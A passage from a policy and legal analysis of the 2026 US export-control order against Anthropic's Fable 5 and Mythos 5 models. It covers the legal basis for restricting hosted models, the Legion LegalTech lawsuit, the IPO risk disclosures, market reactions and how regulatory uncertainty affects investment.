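- The government will get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and Anthropic's engineers will work beside the testers.
- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and share its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- The company will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
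- It will also work toward a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

The first commitment goes beyond the June 2 executive order, which leaves each developer free to decide whether to offer access. Anthropic can still refuse in principle, but the letter, as quoted by Spencer Fane, lets Commerce consider a new license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The exact terms of the commitments are not public, so outsiders can't tell what would count as breaking them, and Anthropic may not be sure either.

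Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. If officials adopted such a scale and stated the score at which they would act, labs would have something close to a published test. Anthropic promised only that it would use the scale for its own responses.

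### What a lab could have known

On June 8, Anthropic knew that officials were nervous, which is different from knowing a rule. It had worked with several agencies on the approach behind the executive order, and the White House says it had already threatened Anthropic with export controls. The table applies the five questions set out earlier.

| Question | What Anthropic could have known on June 8 | What any lab could have learned by July 1 |
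|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No. The NSA had no finished benchmark, and no public rule singled out Fable 5 | Partly. An unnamed official said anything at the level of Mythos or above must go through the administration |
| Test | No. Officials had tested the safeguards but had set no passing score | No. One fix satisfied officials in one case, and they announced no standard |
| Timing | No. The order's 30 days applied before release, and nothing covered a recall | No. One case took 14 days to a partial return and 18 to a full one |
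| Remedy | Partly. Published rules allowed "is informed" letters, but Commerce had never used this power on an AI model | Partly. Commerce can impose a license requirement overnight and lift it in exchange for commitments |
| Appeal | No. The executive order created none | No. The letter lifting the controls promised no notice, hearing or appeal |

Labs knew only a little more about the rules by July 1. The most useful new information, about what the rules cover, came from an anonymous official who spoke to Axios but did not say how a lab should measure "Mythos level". OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in late June at least suggested that the official's remark applied to other companies.

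In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had judged all models by the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the requirement, and who would decide. They wanted a reply by June 26. The June 30 letter did not supply the missing criteria. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the executive order he was supposed to be working alongside disclaims any requirement for approval.

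Administration officials said Anthropic had failed to "honor" that order. On June 8 the order was six days old, and the voluntary framework it called for was still almost two months away. Anthropic had already given the government access and notice, which make up most of a developer's role under the order. Anthropic could also have asked for a written statement that officials had no objection. The statement would not have bound Commerce, but it would have made it harder for officials to say later that Anthropic had ignored them.

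## Whether export law lets the government restrict a hosted model

Export law probably lets the government control who handles the files that make up a model like Fable 5, but whether it also lets the government stop a foreigner from typing a question into the model is much more doubtful. Anthropic obeyed the June 12 letter and negotiated, so it never asked a court to decide. One of its customers sued but dropped the case after access returned, and no later court decision or BIS rule is known to settle the question.

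A hosted model is one that people use over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. If this remote use is an export, Commerce can restrict any lab that sells a hosted model as it restricted Anthropic in June. If it isn't, most of the June restriction depended on Anthropic's willingness to comply.

### From the statute to the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through export regulations. Most everyday items can leave the country without a license, so BIS needs a specific reason to require one, such as what the item can do, where it is going or how the buyer will use it.

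An "is informed" letter creates such a requirement for a single company, effective immediately. BIS sent letters like this to Nvidia as recently as 2025 over products bound for China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Commerce typically uses them to tell a maker of chips or chip equipment privately that it needs a license to deal with particular customers who may be involved in weapons programs, and a broader public restriction often follows (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). The June letter instead covered every foreign person in the world.

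BIS can require a license by letter only for something that already counts as an export. The June letter was therefore lawful only if the export regulations cover the models and if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting or transferring it.

For people inside the United States, Commerce relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person as exporting it to that person's home country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so a French green-card holder could legally have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to identify her.

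### The two grounds in the June letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two sources of authority, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out.

One possible legal ground for the order was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk. But the firm knows of no precedent for using this section to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country. The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

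Commerce could reply that a rule covering only China would be easy to evade through third parties. A reseller in Singapore, for example, might pass its access to a Chinese military unit. This is a decent argument for covering many countries, but it does little to justify covering a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own offices.

The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. It has no list of target countries, and Congress expressly allowed interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is close to what the June letter did.

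But those controls apply to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, and the U.S. Code requires that process to "include a notice and comment period". When setting the level of control, the secretary must also consider the technology's likely users and the countries already subject to export restrictions.

Commerce could therefore impose immediate restrictions aimed at particular countries, but its power to impose worldwide restrictions required a process first. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He may be right about the military intelligence ground, but his claim is hard to reconcile with section 4817 unless officials were relying on an earlier process that had already identified this kind of technology.

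Four members of Congress had asked about this in their June 18 letter to Lutnick. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, names them as Liccardo and Ted Lieu, both California Democrats, and the Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida. They put 12 questions to Commerce. They asked it to name every authority it relied on and, if it had skipped the public notice process, to explain how it could do so. They cite the wrong clause for that process, which is in section 4817(a)(2)(C). They also asked for the factual basis for the military intelligence finding and the names of those who carried out the technical evaluations.

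Their last question, which matters most to other labs, was whether Commerce had sent or intended to send similar letters to other developers, and whether it would write a public rule if it planned to apply the control generally. Kessler's testimony answers part of one question. No public reply to the rest is known.

### What crosses the border when someone sends a prompt

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a bug in some software. Her question goes to a server in the United States, where the model runs and returns text. She never receives the model's weights, design or source code.

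*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, concludes that treating an exchange with a hosted model as a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch". The essay relies partly on a 2016 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). When BIS issued the rule, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Even "merely seeing an item briefly" doesn't necessarily count as a release.

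The essay also compares models with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. A hosted model's user gets even less than object code, since the program never leaves the provider's servers.

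BIS had taken a similar view of cloud services for years. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export if the user received no technology or source code. Companies widely relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website at the end of June.

The House seems to have doubted BIS's authority too. In January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority to do this. The bill is only modest evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. It was still pending on June 30, but if it becomes law, labs will lose much of their best argument.

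The table applies these points to five situations.

| Situation | What the foreign person receives | Is it an export under the existing rules? |
|---|---|---|
| A lab copies a model's weights to a data center in London | The weights | Very likely |
| A lab's foreign employee opens the weight files in San Francisco | The weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A programmer in Toronto sends a prompt | A reply | Doubtful, because the model stays in the United States |
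| A French visitor in Boston sends a prompt | A reply | Doubtful, because the lab may not have released any technology |
| A user abroad gets instructions for building a controlled cyberweapon | Possibly controlled information | Arguable, whatever the status of the model |

### The best case for the government

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software as well as physical goods, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. On this view, it would be odd if the law stopped a company from emailing a hacking manual to a foreign army but let it rent that army a hosted model with an expert hacker's skills.

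That explains why Congress might want the government to have this power, but the government still needs a legal argument that it already does. The best one comes from Rozenshtein, a law professor, and concerns the model's replies rather than the model itself. The export regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some cyberattack tools are controlled items. If Mythos 5 explains to a user abroad how to build one of those tools, the reply itself might be controlled technology. Under this argument, it doesn't matter whether the user received the model, because the user plainly received the reply.

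The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models without specifying any kind of reply or any controlled items that the replies would help someone build. It adds that replies nobody has asked for yet are only potential technology. Both objections to Lutnick's letter are fair, but a more careful letter could avoid the first by naming the controlled items.

Commerce would have trouble justifying a ban on all use, even in a carefully written letter, because most people don't ask a model for dangerous information. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that the model's filters couldn't be trusted to block dangerous replies. That argument depends on how good the filters are, which Anthropic and the administration disputed in June. It would be stronger for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, than for Fable 5.

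Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of extracting its models' abilities this way, and Commerce could cite that accusation against it in court. But a single question from a programmer in Toronto doesn't transfer the model, so distillation is a reason to limit only bulk use by suspicious accounts.

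The argument that access equals release could also weaken the government's case, because the regulations exempt software that a company has already made widely available. If every user of Fable 5 received the model, then Anthropic had already released it to the general public on June 9. The Harvard essay calls this exemption a "plausible out" for Anthropic. But Anthropic couldn't easily have claimed the exemption while also arguing that users never receive the model.

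Other laws would not clearly help the government. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but sanctions law protects "informational materials" and has nothing quite like the "is informed" letter. Commerce could add frontier models to its control list, which would settle whether the regulations cover them, but it would still have to show that using a listed model over the internet is an export.

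### Why the executive order's disclaimer didn't prevent this

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the June 12 letter went against the administration's stated approach. It did, but an agency can contradict a president's policy without breaking the law.

Congress created the export powers by statute, and a president can't repeal a statute with an executive order. Trump could have told Commerce not to use those powers on AI models, but he didn't, and he could have withdrawn such an instruction at any time. A lab can cite the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing if someone claims that the framework itself requires approval, but the disclaimer wouldn't help it contest a letter from BIS.

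### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, brought the only known court challenge to the June letter. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models and had never trained a frontier model itself. Its software team included Canadians working from Canada, whom the letter would have barred from using Fable 5 even if Anthropic had managed to keep the model running for Americans.

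Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded three statutes: the 2018 Act, the emergency powers law behind most sanctions, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It asked the court to cancel the order and to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

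Anthropic did not join the suit. When asked about it, the company said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic was still negotiating with the administration, and a lab that wants its model back within days has little reason to call the government's order illegal.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. By July 31 Legion had dropped the case, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The firm's account doesn't mention any ruling on that question.

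### Did lifting the order make the case moot?

A court can't decide a case that is moot, meaning there is nothing left for the court to fix. Legion's Canadian developers could use Fable 5 again from July 1, so an injunction would have had nothing to stop. But because Legion withdrew, no judge is known to have decided whether the case was moot.

Legion could have tried to continue its lawsuit. A defendant can't always end a case by stopping the challenged conduct while remaining free to resume it. In 2007, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this rule when U.S. Ordnance challenged the State Department over export licenses. The court found "no reasonable expectation of repetition" and no continuing harm, so it held that the case was moot.

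Legion had better facts on the first point. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that when Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on June 26, he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed. His June 30 letter also left open the possibility of a new requirement. Legion would still have had to show that it was itself likely to lose access again, and a small company would have had little reason to pay lawyers to fight an order that was no longer in force.

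In the 2007 case, the appeals court also canceled the lower court's opinion because the dispute had become moot during the appeal. If a lab won quickly in a trial court and Commerce then lifted its order, that ruling might be canceled for the same reason, and the next lab would have to litigate the issue again.

### What a lab could contest

Anthropic's best complaints about the June order, such as the thin evidence behind it, would have been among the hardest to bring to court. Companies usually raise such complaints under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside an arbitrary decision. But the 2018 export law exempts export-control decisions from that Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review, with two exceptions (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024).

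An earlier export law had a similar exemption. In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded that licensing decisions under that law were "final and unreviewable". Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would therefore have faced an immediate objection.

A lab can still argue that Commerce went beyond what Congress allowed, though courts usually require a fairly clear violation when ordinary review is unavailable. Whether remote use is an export suits this kind of claim well because it is a question about the limits of the law, not the quality of the evidence. The missing notice and comment period also suits it, because the exemption removes the Administrative Procedure Act's notice requirement but section 4817 contains its own. A lab might also argue that the exemption covers only decisions made under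 the export law, so it can't protect a decision about something that isn't an export, an argument a judge could find either persuasive or circular.

Fair notice is the principle that the government may not punish people for breaking a rule they had no reasonable way of knowing about. It would have given Anthropic a strong defense if Commerce had tried to penalize it for serving foreigners between June 9 and June 12, because BIS's published opinions at the time suggested that remote use was not an export. It is much less useful against the license requirement, because the letter gave Anthropic notice of what it had to do from then on. The lack of a grace period strengthens the argument for leniency, but courts often let the government act first in an emergency and hear objections afterwards.

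The Constitution also limits what the government can punish. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that she found no "articulable basis" for believing the company would sabotage its model. A lab that could prove an export order was also retaliation for criticism would have a serious claim, but the evidence that the June order was retaliatory is weaker.

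Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its replies are informational materials, like books or films. The Harvard essay says that export regulations lack the protection sanctions law gives such materials. But section 4817 bars Commerce from using it to control any technology described in the sanctions law's list of exceptions, which includes informational materials. So the protection may apply to one of the letter's two grounds. The government would probably answer that the protection covers existing works, whereas a model writes each reply on request.

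### How long a court takes

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March and won on August 27, at least 149 days later. If Legion's case had taken that long, the ruling would have come no earlier than November 19. Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 by September 1, less than three months after launch, and released Fable 5.2 on November 9, so a win would have restored Legion's right to use a model that was two versions out of date.

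The June restriction lasted 18 days. A court can issue a preliminary injunction within weeks, or within days in an emergency, but the company has to show early on that it will probably win. Judges are also reluctant to suspend an order that officials describe as urgent for national security, especially if the evidence is classified.

A lab could avoid some of this delay by preparing its case in advance. It could draft a complaint and gather sworn statements on how its servers work and what users receive. It could also ask a few foreign customers whether they would sue, as Legion did, while the lab went on negotiating. The threat of a lawsuit might then give the lab some leverage in the talks, even if no judge could rule before they ended.

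## How investors learn of the risk and price it

Shareholders in an AI lab can't negotiate with the Commerce Department, and they would struggle to sue over an order addressed to the lab. They can only decide what the shares are worth, given the chance that the government will stop the lab from selling its best product. Until October 2026, they had little except news reports to go on. Then Anthropic published a prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19.

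Anthropic is frank in the prospectus about what happened in June, and investors have still valued the company at well over a trillion dollars. But it is hard to tell from the prospectus or the share price how likely investors think another order is.

### What Anthropic told investors

An American company must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. The form contains the prospectus, which includes a section on the risks to investors. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor vouched for the prospectus, so the risk section is the company's own account.

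Anthropic announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a first draft of its IPO filing. The week before, it had raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 eleven days after the draft was submitted. The private investors had therefore agreed on a price before they could know the government would use export controls this way.

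Reuters had seen a later version by October 2. According to its report, carried by Business Standard as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic described the June shutdown and warned that similar actions could happen again, although the government had lifted the restrictions. Anthropic said such actions could damage its reputation with customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the outcome.

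Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on October 26, and reporters quickly noticed the passages on unequal treatment. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a warning that the company's views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", including enforcement that similar rivals might not face. Anthropic also warns that officials might treat it worse in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It does not name Trump, and it tells investors it expects to keep speaking out about AI policy. Axios quoted another phrase, "disproportionately or selectively targeted", which Political Wire repeated in *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026).

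According to Stanciuc, Anthropic lists the return of export controls and the White House's framework for reviewing models before release as separate risks. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) identifies a third possibility, that future laws or executive orders aimed at dealings with China could require Anthropic to control access more tightly and limit where it deploys its models.

In its S-1, Anthropic warns separately that the dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). After the export order in June, customers could reasonably ask for the same protection against another one.

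The effect of unequal treatment on shareholders depends on which labs they own. If the government restricts only Anthropic, many of its customers will move to Google or OpenAI, so an investor who owns shares in several labs recovers some of the loss. A strict rule for every lab would remove that offset. An investor who holds the whole industry might therefore worry more about a general licensing law than about a dispute between the government and one company, while an Anthropic employee with most of their savings in its stock should worry more about the dispute.

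### How much a warning reveals

A long list of risks is weak evidence that any one of them is likely. Lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders are more likely to sue over a risk the company left out than one it disclosed. The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks, including the possibility that AI could end humanity, in a filing of roughly 300 pages.

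Many companies, especially government contractors, warn that policy changes could hurt them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out. Anthropic's warning is more useful than most because it describes something that has already happened.

Press accounts of the prospectus don't include an estimate of the sales Anthropic lost in June or the exact terms of the commitments it made to get the restrictions lifted. The missing terms matter more because breaking those commitments could lead to a new license requirement.

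Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, outsiders may learn of government action sooner. Nasdaq's rules require listed companies to disclose important news promptly, and a new order to withdraw a flagship model would plainly count. It is much less clear whether an informal request would count. If officials privately asked Anthropic to launch two weeks late, its lawyers would have to decide whether the delay mattered to investors, and they might well conclude that it didn't.

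### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX is the closest comparison, because it owns xAI and went public in June. *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (The News International, 2026) cites language in SpaceX's prospectus about fostering strong relationships, alongside the usual warnings from government contractors. A contractor mostly fears losing the government as a customer. Anthropic must disclose a broader risk to investors, because the June order stopped it from selling to private customers with no connection to the government.

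The first public version of SpaceX's prospectus could hardly have included a similar warning, because it must predate the June 12 order. Companies have to publish a prospectus weeks before they list, and SpaceX's shares were already trading by June 18. A shorter warning from SpaceX is therefore poor evidence that the government would treat xAI more leniently. SpaceX also has rocket and satellite businesses, so losing an AI model for a month would hurt it less.

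*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. No public prospectus is known yet. When one appears, it will be worth checking how OpenAI describes the limited release of GPT-5.6. Because OpenAI agreed to a request, its lawyers could present the delay as the company's own decision or as a sign of what the government might do next.

### The market's reaction in June

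Anthropic had no public share price when the order arrived. Contracts tied to its private valuation reportedly fell about 3 to 4% on one trading venue. Few people trade such contracts, so a single seller can move the price by that much, and a buyer might not have been able to buy many at the quoted price.

For comparison, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates from prediction markets that news of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue lowered the company's value by about 4%. If both figures are roughly right, traders took the shutdown of Anthropic's best model about as seriously as one mildly disappointing quarter.

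Lost sales alone cannot explain even a 3.5% fall, which is about $34 billion on a valuation of $965 billion. Stan gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.2 billion, or about $90 million a day. If the company had sold nothing during the 18-day restriction, it would have lost about $1.6 billion, but it kept selling its older models. Anyone who marked the company down by $34 billion must have been thinking about later orders.

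Olek Skwarczek of Multiples.vc, an analyst quoted by Oninvest, made much the same distinction at the time. He said that the order would have little effect on Anthropic or the AI market if the administration reversed it, but that permanent oversight from Washington would be a serious risk.

The fall in price alone isn't enough to calculate how much more likely traders thought a permanent restriction had become. The fall should equal the increase in the chance of a restriction multiplied by the share of Anthropic's value that it would destroy. A 3.5% fall could therefore mean that traders saw a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing 35% of the value (0.10 × 0.35), or a 5-point increase in the chance of losing 70% (0.05 × 0.70).

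### FutureSearch's forecasts before and after the order

The forecasting company FutureSearch published a financial forecast for Anthropic before the order, repeated it on June 18, while both models were offline, and updated some of the numbers on July 1, after Commerce lifted the restriction. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) reports the results. In the table, "market value" means the value of the whole company 90 days after its IPO. FutureSearch gave the value a 10% chance of being below the low end and a 10% chance of being above the high end.

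| Forecast | Before the order | June 18 | After the order was lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Market value, low end | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
| Market value, high end | $1.60 trillion | $1.84 trillion | Not given |
| IPO date, median | December 20, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | November 2026 |
| IPO date, late end | May 2027 | April 2028 | During 2027 |
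| Chance of an IPO before May 21, 2027 | 88% | 78% | Not given |

After the order, FutureSearch left its forecast of Anthropic's revenue for May 2027 at about $93 billion a year, partly because the company's fast-growing coding product ran on older models that the order didn't affect. But it raised its probability for a scenario of lasting federal friction from 10% to 22%.

FutureSearch expected the delay to come mostly from paperwork. Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its main product. No AI company had needed to explain this before, and the SEC's reviewers would want to examine the explanation. One extra round of questions could push the share sale into 2027.

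FutureSearch's median valuation of Anthropic rose despite the order because SpaceX had gone public in the same few days. SpaceX's bankers priced it at $1.77 trillion, and it traded above $2 trillion on its first day. Investors were evidently willing to pay a great deal for very large companies with an AI business, so FutureSearch raised its estimates.

This means the median can't be used to measure the order's effect. Suppose SpaceX's success alone would have raised the $1.05 trillion estimate by 7% and the order alone would have lowered it by 3%. The new median would be about $1.09 trillion (1.05 × 1.07 × 0.97). But a 4% rise from SpaceX and no effect from the order would give about the same figure. FutureSearch attributes the whole increase to SpaceX, but it did not publish a version of the forecast that left SpaceX out.

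The low end is more informative because it fell by $123 billion even as SpaceX's success was pushing estimates up, so the order's own effect on the worst cases was, if anything, larger. After Commerce lifted the restriction, FutureSearch restored about $93 billion of the $123 billion. It did not restore the rest because it reasoned that investors now knew the government could impose such a restriction.

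These are one forecaster's opinions, and the July numbers are not independent support for the June ones, because FutureSearch predicted in June that a reversal would undo most of the damage, then used its July forecasts on the same questions to conclude that it had. The IPO came in November, slightly before the median date forecast in June, but this is little evidence for either the 88% or the 78% forecast over the other, since both made an IPO likely. The valuation forecast can't be scored until February 2027.

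### The share price since November

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the planned range of $70 to $78. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing Axios. The buyers had been able to read about the June order for more than three weeks. They paid over 50% more than private investors had agreed to in May, before the order.

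That shows the risk did not deter buyers, but they may still have priced it in. Anthropic had grown so much in between that its third-quarter revenue exceeded its revenue for the whole first half of the year. Perhaps the shares would have sold for $86 if Commerce had never sent its letter, but there is no way to know.

Anthropic's share price swung sharply in the first days of trading. The shares opened at $111.50, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, and closed that day at just over $97. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* that they were down more than 10% at one point on November 20, during a wider sell-off of AI stocks. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) also described weak enthusiasm for the sector.

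Anthropic's share price was below $83 by November 24. By December 2 it had risen 34% in a week, according to *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026). On December 4 it reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within minutes of the market's opening, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (每日经济新闻, 2026).

None of these moves has a known connection with government review. A fair test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies over the same hours around a surprise policy announcement. That test is not yet possible because no order against an Anthropic model has been reported since the shares began trading.

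Anthropic's shares fell 9% on the morning of November 24, while CoreWeave and Nebius, two companies that rent out computing power for AI, fell 8% (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). Only about one percentage point of Anthropic's fall therefore needs an explanation specific to the company. The day before, Anthropic's shares had fallen while other AI stocks rose, and Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, pointed to the company's unusual governance and the supply of shares.

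One can invent a policy explanation for almost any of these dates. The 34% rise, for example, came in a week when Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new frontier models, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that shareholders favor delayed launches.

### When it pays to wait

Government review could also make labs delay spending until they learn the rules. Ben Bernanke, later chair of the Federal Reserve, set out the founding version of the theory behind such delays in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983). If a company can't undo an investment and will soon learn something important about it, the company may do better to wait, even when the investment looks profitable today.

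Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab can spend $10 billion on a new model and the computers to run it, and can't get the money back once it is spent. Within a year the government will announce how it will treat such models. There is a 60% chance of a lenient rule, which would make the project worth $18 billion, and a 40% chance of a strict one, which would make it worth $4 billion.

| Choice | Gain under a lenient rule | Gain under a strict rule | Expected gain |
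|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | $8 billion | −$6 billion | 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 6 = $2.4 billion |
| Wait, then decide | $8 billion | 0, because the lab doesn't build | 0.6 × 8 = $4.8 billion |

Spending now is profitable on average, but waiting doubles the expected gain. The $2.4 billion difference is the expected loss the lab avoids under the strict rule (0.4 × 6). If the lenient rule made the project worth $30 billion instead of $18 billion, both expected gains would be larger, but waiting would still be ahead by $2.4 billion. Only the bad outcomes affect how much a company gains by waiting, which Bernanke called the bad news principle.

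So far the example assumes that waiting loses nothing, which is badly wrong for AI labs. If a rival launches first, the project will be worth less when the lab builds it. Waiting is no longer better once the delay takes more than $4 billion off the $18 billion, since 0.6 × (14 − 10) is $2.4 billion, the same as spending now. A lab that expects to lose a quarter of its payoff by arriving a year late should go ahead without knowing the rule.

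The value of waiting also depends on whether the rule arrives on time. Suppose delay costs the lab $2 billion if the rule is lenient and nothing if it is strict, because a strictly limited product would lose little to rivals. If the rule arrives within the year, waiting has an expected gain of $3.6 billion (0.6 × 6). If it doesn't and the lab builds anyway, the expected gain is only $1.2 billion (0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 − 10). Waiting therefore beats spending now only if the rule has more than an even chance of arriving within the year.

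This last condition is a problem in Washington. Kessler, the head of BIS, also told the House committee in July that he expects the government to write more rules on frontier model releases, S&P Global reported. A lab might take that as a reason to wait, but he gave no date it could plan around. If officials keep deciding case by case, the uncertainty will never end, because they will have to decide again for each new model. A lab that waited a year would learn only how officials had treated earlier models.

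The theory applies much less to people buying shares, because a shareholder who misjudges the rules can sell the next day, at a loss but without having to dismantle anything. Investors in a listed company therefore tend to respond to uncertainty by paying less for its shares, while the company has to decide whether to build.

### Evidence from elections

It's hard to measure the effect of policy uncertainty on investment, because governments often change the rules during economic trouble, when companies would be cutting investment anyway. Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook addressed this problem in *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (2012) by studying national elections, many of which take place on dates fixed years in advance, regardless of the economy. Across 48 countries between 1980 and 2005, companies invested an average of 4.8% less in election years than in other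 years, after allowing for economic conditions and growth opportunities.

This is good evidence that companies wait when they don't know who will make the rules. But waiting is unusually attractive before an election, because the question will be settled on a known date, whereas a lab unsure about BIS can't tell when it will get an answer. Most of the companies in the study also weren't in a race where a few months' delay could lose them their lead, so the effect on AI labs might well be smaller.

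### Have unclear rules deterred investment in AI?

Frontier AI companies had their best year ever for raising money in 2026, which suggests that unclear rules did not frighten investors badly. SpaceX raised a record $75 billion from the public in June, and Anthropic broke that record in November with $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The government had shut Anthropic down five months earlier, and the framework was still unpublished. Sam Altman said the week of Anthropic's IPO that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, as Stan noted, but Altman has an interest in saying so because he has shares to sell next year.

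Spending plans are equally hard to reconcile with the idea that labs are frightened. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand before the IPO. Some of those contracts were probably signed before June, but a company that expected the government to keep its best models off the market for long would be foolish to promise so much. Anthropic also says in its prospectus that growth in computing power is central to its plans.

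Labs can also put their computing power to other uses if a review delays a release, so most of the investment stays useful. If officials held back a new flagship model for three months, Anthropic could use the same servers to run its older models, train the next one or do research. A permanent ban on serving foreign customers would be far more damaging, because there might not be enough American demand to keep the servers busy.

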